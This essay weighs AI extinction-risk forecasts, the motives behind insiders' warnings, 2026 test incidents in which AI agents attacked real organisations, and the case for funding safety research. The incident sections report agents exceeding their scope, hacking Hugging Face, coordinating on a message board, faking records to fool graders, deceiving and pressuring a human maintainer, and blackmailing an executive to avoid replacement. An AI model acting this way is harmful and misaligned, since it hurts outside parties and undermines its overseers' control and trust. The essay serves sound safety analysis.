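In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute checked the short-term forecasts from its tournament. Superforecasters had put the chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 2.3%, and the experts had put it at 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. Across all the questions whose outcomes were known by then, including many unrelated to AI, the two groups were about equally accurate. The most accurate forecasters weren't noticeably more or less worried about extinction than the others.

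AI surprised both groups, but it surprised the less worried superforecasters more than the experts. That is a reason to give the superforecasters' low estimates somewhat less weight, though not to adopt the experts' estimates instead, since the experts had also thought gold very unlikely.

### What divides worried and sceptical forecasters

The institute wanted to know why months of argument had changed so few minds. For a 2024 study, it brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters. It asked them to find questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their views about the rest of the century.

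By the end, the worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. One of the best questions they found for narrowing the gap was whether an evaluator such as METR would conclude that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The institute expected the answer to one of the top questions to narrow the gap by only about one percentage point.

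The two groups agreed much more about the distant future. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group a 40% chance, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years. Part of their dispute about this century therefore seems to be about speed, since the sceptics mostly expected slower change, with more time for people to respond. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the institute's finding that many of the disagreements came from worldview differences that go well beyond AI.

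The two groups had the same evidence and plenty of time to discuss it, but their estimates remained more than a hundredfold apart. Most of the difference must come from what they believed before they looked at the evidence, which makes it hard to treat either number as a measurement.

### The current panel and a corrected result

Since June 2025 the institute has also run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which surveys more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. The same people answer repeatedly, so the institute will eventually be able to see who forecasts well. The experts include staff of frontier companies, but only 20 of the 76 industry experts listed at the panel's launch worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia.

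The institute corrected the wording of one of its first results. It had described a "rapid" scenario for progress by 2030, in which AI compresses years of research into days or weeks, and asked the panellists what share of the panel would choose that scenario in December 2030 as the closest match to reality. The average answer was 23%, which the institute first reported as the chance the average expert gave to the scenario.

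An expert who is 99% sure that 30% of the panel will choose rapid progress should answer 30%, and so should one who is only 51% sure of it. Similarly, a forecast that a candidate will get 55% of the vote doesn't mean she has a 55% chance of winning. After readers pointed this out, the institute changed the text to say that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to pick the rapid scenario. Readers can't tell from that figure how likely the experts think rapid progress is.

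The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the eighth round of forecasts, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, and the median superforecaster in 2047. To meet the definition, a system has to do at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation better than a professional who outperforms nine in ten of their colleagues, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

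The round also included a short-range question about METR's estimate of the longest software task, measured by the time a human expert needs, that AI can complete with 80% reliability. The best result was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3.1 hours. The median expert didn't expect AI to reach eight hours, less than one and a half doublings from the Mythos result, until 2030. The forecasters may still be right about 2030, but they seem to have underestimated the speed of progress again.

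### From short-range accuracy to extinction

Forecasters who keep underestimating AI may also be underestimating the risk of extinction, but that depends on why their estimate of the risk was low.

Suppose a superforecaster gives a 20% chance that somebody builds superintelligence by 2100, and a 2% chance that it then kills everyone. Her estimate of extinction is 0.4%. If she concludes from the benchmarks that she underestimated the pace of progress, and raises the first figure to 60%, her estimate of extinction rises to 1.2%. Even if she becomes certain of superintelligence, it rises only to 2%. To reach Hubinger's 10%, she has to raise the second figure, which concerns alignment and control, and forecasts of maths scores don't test that. Short-range accuracy is good evidence that a forecaster understands the pace of AI development, but that pace is only one part of the argument for extreme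 risk.

Tetlock is involved in an attempt to get closer to the second part, the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, which Harford (2026) describes in *The problem with P(doom)*. In this project, AI systems estimate the chance of AI causing losses of various sizes, from a billion pounds or a thousand lives up to a tenth of the world's population. The smaller losses are, or may soon be, common enough for people to check the forecasts.

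The AI forecasters give less than a 0.5% chance that AI kills about a billion people by 2030, and less than 5% by 2050. They put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2050 at 8.5%. They may be repeating what people have written, so their numbers deserve no special trust yet. The method resembles the asteroid calculation, which uses small impacts to estimate large ones, but asteroids of all sizes obey the same physics. If a badly aligned system behaved well until it was strong enough to take over, a long run of small losses, or of none at all, would be little evidence about the large one. The project could still discredit forecasters who do badly on the small losses, which no one can do now.

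### Who gains from a warning, and who gains from silence

An insider's warning is evidence of serious danger only if she is more likely to give it when the danger is serious than when it isn't. Suppose she would speak out with 60% probability if the danger is serious and 20% if it isn't. Her warning should then triple a listener's odds that the danger is serious, raising a probability of 5% to about 14%. If she would speak out either way because it helps to sell shares, the listener should stay at 5% and not go lower, because a bad motive can make a warning worthless but doesn't make it evidence of safety.

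People suspect various motives behind the warnings. Axios reports that many people saw Hubinger's post, which came weeks before a share sale that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion, as fear marketing. Warning that a product might end the world also implies that it is powerful. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* mentions the opposite suspicion, that calls to slow down come from companies looking for a way out of ruinous spending. The suspicion that large firms want rules their smaller rivals can't afford applies mainly to warnings that come with a proposed law. Coxon's and Hubinger's posts didn't propose one.

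People can also gain personally from a dramatic forecast. Harford gives the example of Roger Babson, an early economic forecaster who applied Newton's ideas to the economy. The approach didn't work especially well, but Babson prospered by advertising the forecasts that had come true.

Coxon anticipated the charge and wrote, "This is not a marketing stunt" (quoted in The Washington Times, 2026). His denial is almost no evidence by itself, because someone running a marketing stunt would write the same. His departure is stronger evidence, since he had just left the company whose product he would supposedly have been promoting. And if he is right that executives soften their fears for the press, their public statements understate their concern, whereas the marketing theory predicts that they would exaggerate it.

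Fortune (2026) reports that Joe Benton, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". The magazine counts Coxon's resignation as at least the fifth notable safety-motivated exit or mass statement from frontier companies since 2023. The statements from Benton, Hubinger and Marks make it hard to believe that Coxon invented his colleagues' fears. But they don't each triple the odds again, because the three work at the same company and have heard many of the same arguments. If one of them is mistaken about the danger, the others may well be mistaken for the same reason.

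The incentives to keep quiet are at least as strong. An employee with unsold shares has little reason to frighten investors just before a share sale, and a researcher who wants another job in the industry has to consider how future employers will react. OpenAI once had exit agreements under which departing staff could lose shares they had already earned if they criticised the company. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign in 2024, putting most of his family's wealth at risk, and OpenAI dropped the terms after journalists reported them. Ordinary confidentiality agreements can still stop employees from publishing the test results that worry them, which leaves outsiders with a risk estimate but not the reasons for it.

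Nobody can say which set of incentives is stronger overall, partly because they differ from person to person. A chief executive raising money has more to gain from a frightening product than an engineer whose savings are in the company's shares. A warning is generally better evidence of sincerity when giving it harms the speaker's own interests.

According to Reuters and Financial Times reports cited by the Los Angeles Times, a leaked copy of Anthropic's prospectus included a warning that the company's work could pose "existential risks to humanity". Companies that sell shares in the United States can be sued for leaving out important risks, so their lawyers tend to list everything that might go wrong, however unlikely. The warning therefore doesn't indicate how likely Anthropic thinks the risk is, though it shows that the company was willing to state the risk in a legal document for investors,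 and not only in essays and posts.

Narayanan and Kapoor raise the possibility that the warnings are sincere but wrong, which they say few people have considered. They don't think the warnings are a ploy or that the response to Coxon was coordinated. Most of the argument about motives overlooks the possibility of sincere error. Showing that Hubinger means what he says answers the charge of marketing, but he could still be mistaken. Outsiders could judge whether he is right much more reliably if they saw the test results and incident records that persuaded him.

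## What current systems show about losing control

In the summer of 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) each reported that AI agents had attacked real people or organisations during tests of their hacking ability. The reports give outsiders some of the incident records they usually lack. None of these episodes was a loss of control, because people could always shut the agents down.

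An AI system can escape human control only if it is capable of escaping, is inclined to try, and has an opportunity. A system can be capable of escaping without being inclined to try. In these tests, the testers deliberately supplied much of the opportunity by turning off the filters that normally block dangerous requests and asking the agents to break into something. The agents' successes are therefore good evidence of capability, but people disagree about how much they reveal about inclination.

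### The intrusion into Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks in which an agent has to use a particular software flaw to break in and retrieve a secret string called a "flag". The agents weren't supposed to be able to reach the internet or one another.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, found during six days at OpenAI. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them found an improvised message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the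 public.

Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran their own code in 41 parts of Hugging Face's live data-processing system and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and linked it to Hugging Face the next day, four days after Hugging Face announced the break-in.

OpenAI blames a rare combination of impossible tasks, a model trained to be very persistent, and messages that drew agents away from their assigned work. The evidence that impossible tasks contributed is strong. Of the 898 tasks, 198 have never been solved by any model, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one.

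The two reports differ on what the agents were looking for. OpenAI writes that the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had worked out, within hours of setting up the board, how to calculate the flag for any task. They held these flags back because they had read the benchmark's paper and concluded that a grader would check how they had got them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that grader worked. But OpenAI wasn't running such a check, so the agents could have got full marks by submitting the flags they already had.

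This fits the ordinary explanation, that the agents were single-mindedly trying to pass a badly designed test. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's report, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously, according to Fortune (2026). When Hugging Face cut off access, some of the remaining agents just wrote that they would wait. OpenAI had also trained its models to work together through an official collaboration tool, which may explain why they responded so readily to messages from strangers. When OpenAI later ran ExploitGym with the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT, the tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100.

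The alarming reading starts from what the agents wrote during the attack. Wijk and colleagues report that agents recognised the attack as outside their task and unethical, and joined because they thought it would help the group. Of 533 agents already using the board before the attack, more than 90% took part. At least one agent refused, calling the activity malicious. Agents also gave one another assignments, and some recruited others, persuading agents that were low on budget to run experiments that would probably ruin their own chances of passing.

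The agents collected passwords and computing resources as a means to their task, as instrumental convergence predicts, so the worry about loss of control remains even if their behavior is described as narrow task-seeking. But, as Christiano noted, they didn't treat people as obstacles.

The evidence on concealment is mixed. At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts that Wijk and colleagues studied contain faked records of what an agent had done. All the fakes they found were small, obvious trials, and where agents explained their aim, it was to fool the automated grader, not people. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors see. This seems inconsistent with the altered entries in transcripts that OpenAI supplied, unless the two reports refer to different logs. The agents did not try to disguise their written reasoning, which is how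 investigators know so much about their plans.

OpenAI reviewed the training of the model behind most of the activity in the attack and found that cheating had increased as training went on. In one case, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a way to read the original, copied it exactly and earned a reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. The model also probed systems outside its tasks more as training continued. This is much stronger evidence than the break-in alone that rewarding results can teach a model to cheat, because it shows cheating increasing while training rewarded it.

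Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several signs and failed to act on them. In late May, an internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, an alarm led staff to an ExploitGym run, but on-call staff decided they didn't need to stop it. A week later, the agents' traffic crashed a server, and staff discovered that agents had gained administrator access to it. OpenAI closed that route and resumed testing on 7 July, but agents had a new message board running the next day. By 19 July, other agents had gained administrator control of part of OpenAI's own research systems. OpenAI then shut everything down and rebuilt the affected systems. People were still able to stop the agents, but it took them about eight weeks from the first signs.

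To separate the two readings, researchers would have to find out how far the agents would have gone. The Decoder lists questions that METR wants such investigations to answer, including whether an agent would have done something more severe in other circumstances and whether particular training runs caused the behaviour. Both questions were outside the scope that OpenAI agreed with Wijk and colleagues, who also couldn't run the research model because OpenAI had blocked access to it. With access, they could have removed the impossible tasks, or made cheating possible only by harming someone. If the attacks had stopped in both cases, the ordinary reading would be much more plausible.

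### Anthropic's three breaches

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs for anything similar. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents in six runs, or about one run in 23,500. In each incident, Anthropic had told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access and that its task was to break into a fictional target. But the model could reach the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that provided the test environment.

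| Model | What it did | How it responded to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | In four runs, broke into a real company that shared the fictional target's name, reaching several hundred rows of live data | Realised in all four runs that the system was real, and carried on |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a booby-trapped software package, which ran on 15 real systems | Wrote that this would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, then decided it was in a simulation |
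| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Concluded that the target was real, and stopped |

Fortune (2026) reported that the models "broke out" of an isolated environment. Anthropic said that they used a connection somebody had left open and that none of them tried to escape.

The ordinary explanation is more convincing here than in OpenAI's case. Anthropic had asked the models to attack, set no limits on where they could look, and told them that nothing they could reach was real. Anthropic calls the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, and thinks the models probably wouldn't have used the internet if their instructions had specified which systems were in scope.

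But a false belief doesn't excuse a model that no longer holds it. Opus 4.7 kept attacking after it had written that the company was real, though in two of the four runs it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise. Mythos 5's case is worrying for a different reason, which is that a model that can find reasons to dismiss inconvenient evidence could do harm even if its values were excellent. It correctly worked out that publishing the package might be a real attack, then dismissed the idea on very poor evidence, including that the computers gave the year as 2026.

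People also took a long time to notice. The earliest incident dates from April, but Anthropic didn't find it until July. The two affected organisations it managed to reach hadn't detected anything.

Anthropic is somewhat reassured that its newest model was the one that stopped. But it warns against reading much into this, because each model faced a different scenario. The internal model might have carried on in Opus 4.7's scenario, where the real company had the same name as the target.

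Anthropic could test this by running all three models many times in all three scenarios, using a sealed copy of the systems the models attacked. In half the runs, the instructions would repeat the false statement about internet access. In the other half, they would describe the situation accurately and list the permitted targets. If accurate instructions stopped nearly all the attacks, careless testing would be the main explanation. If a model often kept attacking after writing that its target was real and out of bounds, the fault would be in the model.

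### The UK institute's 122 runs

AISI's tests included Mythos 5 again, this time with internet access that the testers deliberately allowed. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking challenge by seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
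| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

The overall rate was 8%, but it varied widely between models, and Mythos 5 went out of bounds in 21% of its runs. Even that figure is hard to interpret because the nine runs weren't independent decisions. Most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort, and later agents found and used the public messages and reusable accounts it left. An agent that started without this help might have behaved better.

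In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers and invented several identities to press one of them to approve the code. When someone challenged it in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also sent messages and files to real people to get them or their AI assistants to run harmful code. This agent tried to deceive people, which AISI says it had never observed before, while OpenAI's agents had mostly tried to deceive a grading program.

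A more ordinary explanation of this case also has good support. Mistakes in the instructions for some runs led the agent to conclude that it couldn't solve the challenge without going beyond its intended limits. Nobody had told the agents to leave real people alone. AISI can't yet say when the agent understood that its actions were real, or how far it believed they were part of a fictional test. But the mistaken instructions don't fully explain what happened, because the agent behaved the same way in some runs where it had the instructions it needed to solve the challenge properly.

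AISI's containment record is better than OpenAI's. AISI stopped all the runs within about an hour of the first alert, although by then the activity had gone on for up to three days. No agent tried to break out of the isolated machines into AISI's other systems. The most serious attempts all failed, and the investigation has found no resulting harm. A human maintainer refused the malicious code, and a member of the public who was suspicious of it opened it only in a secure environment. But in several cases the outcome depended on one person being careful, and AISI admits the margin was narrow.

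Pinsent Masons reports that some commentators suspected the incidents were a stunt to show off the developers' new tools. That explanation doesn't fit AISI well, because it is a government body with no model to sell and its report mostly describes its own mistakes.

AISI could learn more from a simple experiment that corrects the faulty instructions and adds one sentence forbidding the agents to contact people or alter anything outside the challenge. If that sentence stopped the behaviour, the agents had mainly lacked guidance. If some of them carried on and hid it, they would be acting against instructions they had understood, which is much closer to what worries researchers. AISI also plans a review by METR, which could compare what the agents wrote about the people they contacted with what the agents did next.

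### What a staged experiment can show

One weakness of the experiments proposed above is that a model may guess it is in an experiment. This matters much less for measuring capability than for measuring inclination. If an agent breaks into a well-defended system once, it is able to do so, whether or not it thought the situation was real. A failure proves less, since the agent might have succeeded with better tools or more time. Inclination is how often a model would do something in the situations it really meets, but in a staged experiment the researchers choose the situation.

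In Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), researchers gave models control of a fictional company's email, where they could read that an executive planned to replace them and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs. This shows that the model could recognise the secret as leverage and write a usable threat to preserve itself. But the researchers had deliberately left it few other ways to avoid replacement, so the 96% isn't an estimate of how often it would blackmail an ordinary customer.

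Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model would make threats in 96% of such emergencies, but that one arises only once in ten million conversations. Almost no user would ever see a threat, but seven billion conversations a week would still produce about 670 of them. The experiment measures only how the model responds to the emergency, so researchers also need to know how often it arises to estimate the real danger.

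The blackmail experiment also shows how much a model's behavior can vary with whether it thinks it is being tested. In one version, which asked Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test, the model blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real and 6.5% of those where it wrote that it was in a test. A developer who saw only the second group would have thought the model far safer than it was in the first. Other experiments could make a model look more dangerous than it is, if it treats an obviously artificial scene as a story and plays the villain.

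In the break-ins of 2026, agents attacked Hugging Face and an open-source maintainer, real targets that they found without a script leading them there. This makes the break-ins somewhat better evidence about agents' inclinations than the blackmail experiment. But the break-ins began as hacking tests with safeguards turned off, so they are weak evidence about how often an agent would attack someone during an ordinary task such as booking a flight.

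In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems lack the capabilities to cause a loss of control but are improving in relevant areas, such as working autonomously. They also found that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in tests, so testers could miss a dangerous capability before release.

They published that in February 2026, five months before the attack on Hugging Face. They wrote then that agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, but that leading systems struggled to recover from basic errors in longer work. By July, some of OpenAI's agents were running for days, and one that was short of budget passed its notes to a successor with more budget. This makes agents' trouble with long tasks less reassuring. It doesn't overturn the broader judgement,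 because the agents still depended on computers that OpenAI could turn off.

### How much AI research AI now does

How long that judgement holds depends partly on whether AI has begun to speed up its own development. In September 2026 Anthropic published a measure of how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads", with people supervising. The share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so the figure partly reflects Claude's assessment of its own work. The company also found no sustained doubling in the pace of progress due to AI.

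A company can hand over a quarter of its research to AI within six months and still not see its progress double. Suppose a project takes 100 days, and AI takes over 26 days of the work and finishes it instantly. The other 74 days of work take as long as before, so the project goes about 1.35 times as fast. To double the speed, AI would have to remove 50 days. This is only a rough guide, because AI also helps with work that people lead, and because it may have taken over the tasks that were quickest to begin with.

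The inquiry into the Hugging Face attack is a more detailed example of research done largely by AI. Wijk and colleagues had over a thousand transcripts, most of them extremely long, so they gave much of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. They used about $400,000 of computing in six days, and say such an investigation would have been completely infeasible in that time without AI.

The quality was much less impressive. One agent overlooked a large amount of data when making a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents often adopted the viewpoint of whichever agent they were reading about. In one case, the summary did not make clear that an agent had acted maliciously and deceptively when it submitted code to Hugging Face under an innocent description. Wijk and colleagues think a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided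 most of these errors.

They also couldn't rule out that the agents had misled them on purpose. GPT-5.6 Sol was helping to investigate an attack it had taken part in. They noticed no lies but weren't confident they would have caught one. In this case, at least, people had to rely on AI to review AI, as Christiano had predicted, and they already had trouble checking the result.

Some researchers expect the remaining human share of the work to shrink quickly. A paper by 22 authors, dated 28 September 2026, cites tentative extrapolations in which, by mid-2028, AI could automate research projects that take months. Such forecasts assume that recent trends continue. Bengio and colleagues considered it plausible that progress up to 2030 would slow down, keep its current pace, or accelerate dramatically if AI began to speed up AI research. The share of work that Claude leads doesn't show which of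 these is happening. If that share kept rising while new models improved no faster than before, something else, such as limited computing power for experiments, would be holding research back. A feedback loop like the one Good described would make models improve faster with each generation, without a matching increase in staff or chips.

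## The case for safety research before the danger is proven

If AI begins to speed up its own development, people may have little time between clear evidence of danger and the arrival of the systems they fear. Nobody knows whether that will happen, and the argument for starting safety research now doesn't require anyone to know. It has four premises:

- Losing control of AI could be irreversible.
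- Learning how to prevent it will probably take years.
- Conclusive evidence of the danger may arrive too late for researchers to begin that work.
- The research costs little beside the loss it might prevent.

Together, the two premises about time imply that waiting for proof could leave too little time for the research. Suppose researchers need eight years to find a reliable way of supervising systems smarter than themselves, and conclusive evidence appears three years before anyone builds such a system. If they wait for the evidence, they finish five years after the system is built. These numbers are invented, but safety research can be slow. Irving says researchers still have no good solution to the flaw in debate that Barnes found years ago.

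Evidence can come late because a dangerous system may work well until the moment it fails. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives the example of the space shuttle Challenger, whose nine successful launches helped lead engineers to neglect safety warnings before the tenth. AI doesn't have such a clean record, since the break-ins of 2026 were warnings of a kind. The premise that evidence can come late is most convincing for a system that behaves well until it is powerful enough that it no longer needs to.

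The same reasoning can also show that research alone won't be enough. If the work takes eight years and the danger is four years away, even researchers who start today will finish too late. This is one reason some people who want more research also want to slow AI development.

### How research differs from a precautionary ban

If the danger turns out to be small, a ban on training stronger models would deprive people of useful AI for very little benefit. Safety research keeps much of its value either way. A monitor built to catch a scheming agent may also catch one that is about to delete a customer's files by mistake. The research might even show that the danger is small, and governments could then drop restrictions with some confidence.

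That is why sceptics such as Narayanan and Kapoor can support safety research, as can most of the researchers AI Impacts surveyed, but the research still has to be worth the money.

### When the research is worth its cost

Let Δp be the amount by which a research programme cuts the probability of a catastrophe, L the loss if the catastrophe happens, and C the cost of the programme. The programme is worth paying for if:

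Δp × L > C

L can be expressed in dollars using the value that US government agencies place on a "statistical life", about $10 million. The figure reflects what people will pay to avoid small risks. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average.

At $10 million per life, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person. This is more than a year of US economic output per person (about $85,000). For 340 million Americans, the total is $34 trillion.

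No research programme is likely to remove the whole risk. Imagine one that costs $10 billion a year for ten years, or $294 per American in total. Its value depends on how much of the 1% risk it removes:

| Share of the 1% risk removed | Δp, in percentage points | Value per American | Value to all Americans | Worth $100 billion? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 1 | $100,000 | $34 trillion | Yes |
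| 10% | 0.1 | $10,000 | $3.4 trillion | Yes |
| 1% | 0.01 | $1,000 | $340 billion | Yes |
| 0.1% | 0.001 | $100 | $34 billion | No |

The programme breaks even if it removes about 0.3% of the risk, lowering it from 1% to 0.997%. Nobody could measure such a small change in a probability that is itself a guess, so supporters of the programme have to argue from what the research would let people do, such as catching a dangerous model before its release.

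The case for early safety research fails if the risk is small enough. At a risk of 0.01% instead of 1%, the same programme would have to remove 29% of the risk to break even, which is a lot to expect from research on systems that don't exist yet. The case also fails if the research doesn't reduce the risk. If the research brings dangerous AI closer without making it safer, it increases the risk, and the programme wouldn't be worth running even if it cost nothing.

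This calculation leaves out the eight billion people who live outside the United States, future generations, and the harm of permanent disempowerment, which people might survive. In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley argue that governments don't need to count future generations to justify spending much more on preventing catastrophes. They think an argument that does count them goes too far, because it implies that people alive today should make extreme sacrifices for even a small cut in risk, and no democratic government could adopt that policy. Counting only people now alive also avoids the worst of the Pascal's wager problem, because L is large but finite, so a small enough Δp fails the test.

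### Jones's model of how much to spend

The economist Charles Jones models this choice in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). He starts from Covid-19, which threatened Americans with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. They responded by cutting back on economic activity, giving up about 4% of GDP. Jones concedes that nobody has shown this was the right amount, but he notes that many experts think the risk from AI is at least as large.

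In the model, a typical American divides income between consumption and lowering the risk. At the end of a period of about ten years, AI either kills everyone or it doesn't, and if it doesn't, she enjoys the rest of her life. If each person spends *x*, the risk of extinction is:

δ(*x*) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀*e*^(−α*Nx*)

Here δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, φ is the share of that risk that spending can remove, *N* is the population, and α is how effective the spending is. The exponential term makes returns diminish, because each extra dollar removes a fixed proportion of the remaining removable risk.

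In the baseline case, Jones assumes that the risk is 1%, that spending can remove at most half of it, and that spending an entire year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. He then finds the share of GDP to spend that makes the person best off.

| Case | Best share of GDP to spend each year | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
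| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% | 0.57% |
| The danger is 20 years away | 10.2% | 0.62% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% | 0.56% |

More effective spending can lower the best share, since people get most of the benefit for less money.

Because all of these inputs are uncertain, he also ran the model 10 million times with randomly chosen values, including a risk anywhere from 0% to 2%. The best share averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65.1% of the runs and zero in 33.1%. The zeros came from runs that combined a low risk with spending that does little to reduce it. If the risk is 0.1% and the other baseline values are unchanged, the best amount is zero.

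However, the baseline result doesn't pass the simple test. Giving up 15.8% of income for ten years would cost each American about $134,000. That would cut the risk from 1% to 0.67%, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million a life, or a quarter of the cost. The March 2025 version of the paper seems to mismatch its units. It measures income over ten-year periods but the value of a life in single years of consumption, which makes a life look about ten times too valuable relative to the spending. With matching units, the first dollar spent in the baseline case buys only about 40 cents' worth of safety, so the best amount to spend is zero.

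On the same assumptions about effectiveness, the first dollar spent on safety research pays for itself only if the risk over the decade is above roughly 2.5%. Hubinger, who puts that risk above 10%, should therefore still want to spend a great deal, while someone who accepts the median superforecaster's estimate of 0.38% by 2100 should not.

But Jones's figure for effectiveness is a guess too. On his curve, the $100 billion programme would remove about 0.12% of the risk, less than half of what it would need to remove to break even if the risk were 1%. But the curve describes spending on the scale of a whole economy, and a few billion dollars for carefully chosen research might achieve far more per dollar, or nothing. In *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, Lashkari praised the paper's simplicity but pointed to the huge uncertainty about its inputs.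 Jones told Gilson (2026) that he couldn't say exactly what the right number is. His model is more useful for showing which quantities matter than for setting a budget.

### What the money would pay for

The Singapore Consensus is the broadest list of specific projects that a few billion dollars could fund. More than 100 people from 11 countries met in April 2025 to discuss it, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and researchers from the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The Singapore Consensus divides technical safety research into three areas: assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and monitoring systems and intervening once they are in use.

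One project in risk assessment is to measure how often a method of control works. In nested oversight, a weak system that people trust checks a somewhat stronger one, which checks a stronger one still. If four such checks each succeed 95% of the time, and their failures are independent, the chain succeeds only about 81% of the time. A group at MIT has outlined a way to estimate the actual success rates. A developer could use these estimates to report how likely its safeguards are to fail, instead of just listing the safeguards.

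To help build trustworthy systems, researchers can create "model organisms", simplified AI systems with a deliberately planted fault. Medical researchers similarly give mice a disease to test a treatment. A researcher might train a model to write sabotaged code whenever it sees a certain phrase, then challenge colleagues who don't know the phrase to find the fault. If they can't find it, they have little reason to trust their method on a model whose faults nobody knows. Song and colleagues cite a survey that found too little work of this kind.

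Monitoring requires good records. Song and colleagues want infrastructure that logs what agents do and a shared system for reporting serious incidents, similar to how rival aircraft makers exchange accident data. Anthropic searched its test runs for break-ins only after OpenAI made its disclosure in July. If OpenAI had reported its first signs of trouble in late May, Anthropic might have looked two months earlier.

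All three projects would be useful even if AI never tries to take control. A badly monitored agent can do expensive damage through an ordinary mistake. Rival companies and countries also have an interest in sharing some of this work, because an accident at one of them could hurt the others.

### A third of the research budget

*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023; published in *Science* in May 2024) made the best-known request for funding. It asked large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. It estimated that only 1–3% of AI publications were about safety.

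That estimate is more than two years old, and publications are a poor guide to spending. Frontier companies publish less and less of their work, and a single experiment on a large model can cost more than dozens of theoretical papers. There is also no agreed way to decide which spending counts as safety. Training on human ratings, for example, also makes chatbots more useful, and a company that counted all of it as safety could get much closer to a third without hiring any more safety researchers.

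If the share of spending is anywhere near the share of publications, raising it to a third would mean at least a tenfold increase. There probably aren't ten times as many experienced safety researchers available to hire, so a sudden increase would achieve less per dollar than a gradual one. This is a reason to start training people early, and it somewhat supports the premise that the work takes years.

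Safety research is limited by computing power as well as money, because many experiments need the same chips that companies use to train models and serve customers. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) models where a lab should find this computing power during a period of rapid AI progress. Taking it only from customer services, mostly near the start of the period, did nearly as well as the best rule tested that also allowed cuts to other research. In the main case, customers lost 11.5% of the services they would otherwise have received over the period.

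If that is right, a company could do much more safety research without falling behind in its other research, although it would lose revenue. But the model assumes that the danger ends when the period of rapid progress does. It also assumes that what researchers learn about safety depends on their share of the company's computing power, not the amount. That would mean a small lab that gave half its chips to safety would learn as much as a large one that did the same, which seems unlikely.

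### Whether anyone can study systems that don't exist

An obvious objection to early research is that nobody can make a machine safe before knowing how it works. Amodei's view that the models of 2023 were too primitive to teach researchers much about alignment partly supports this objection.

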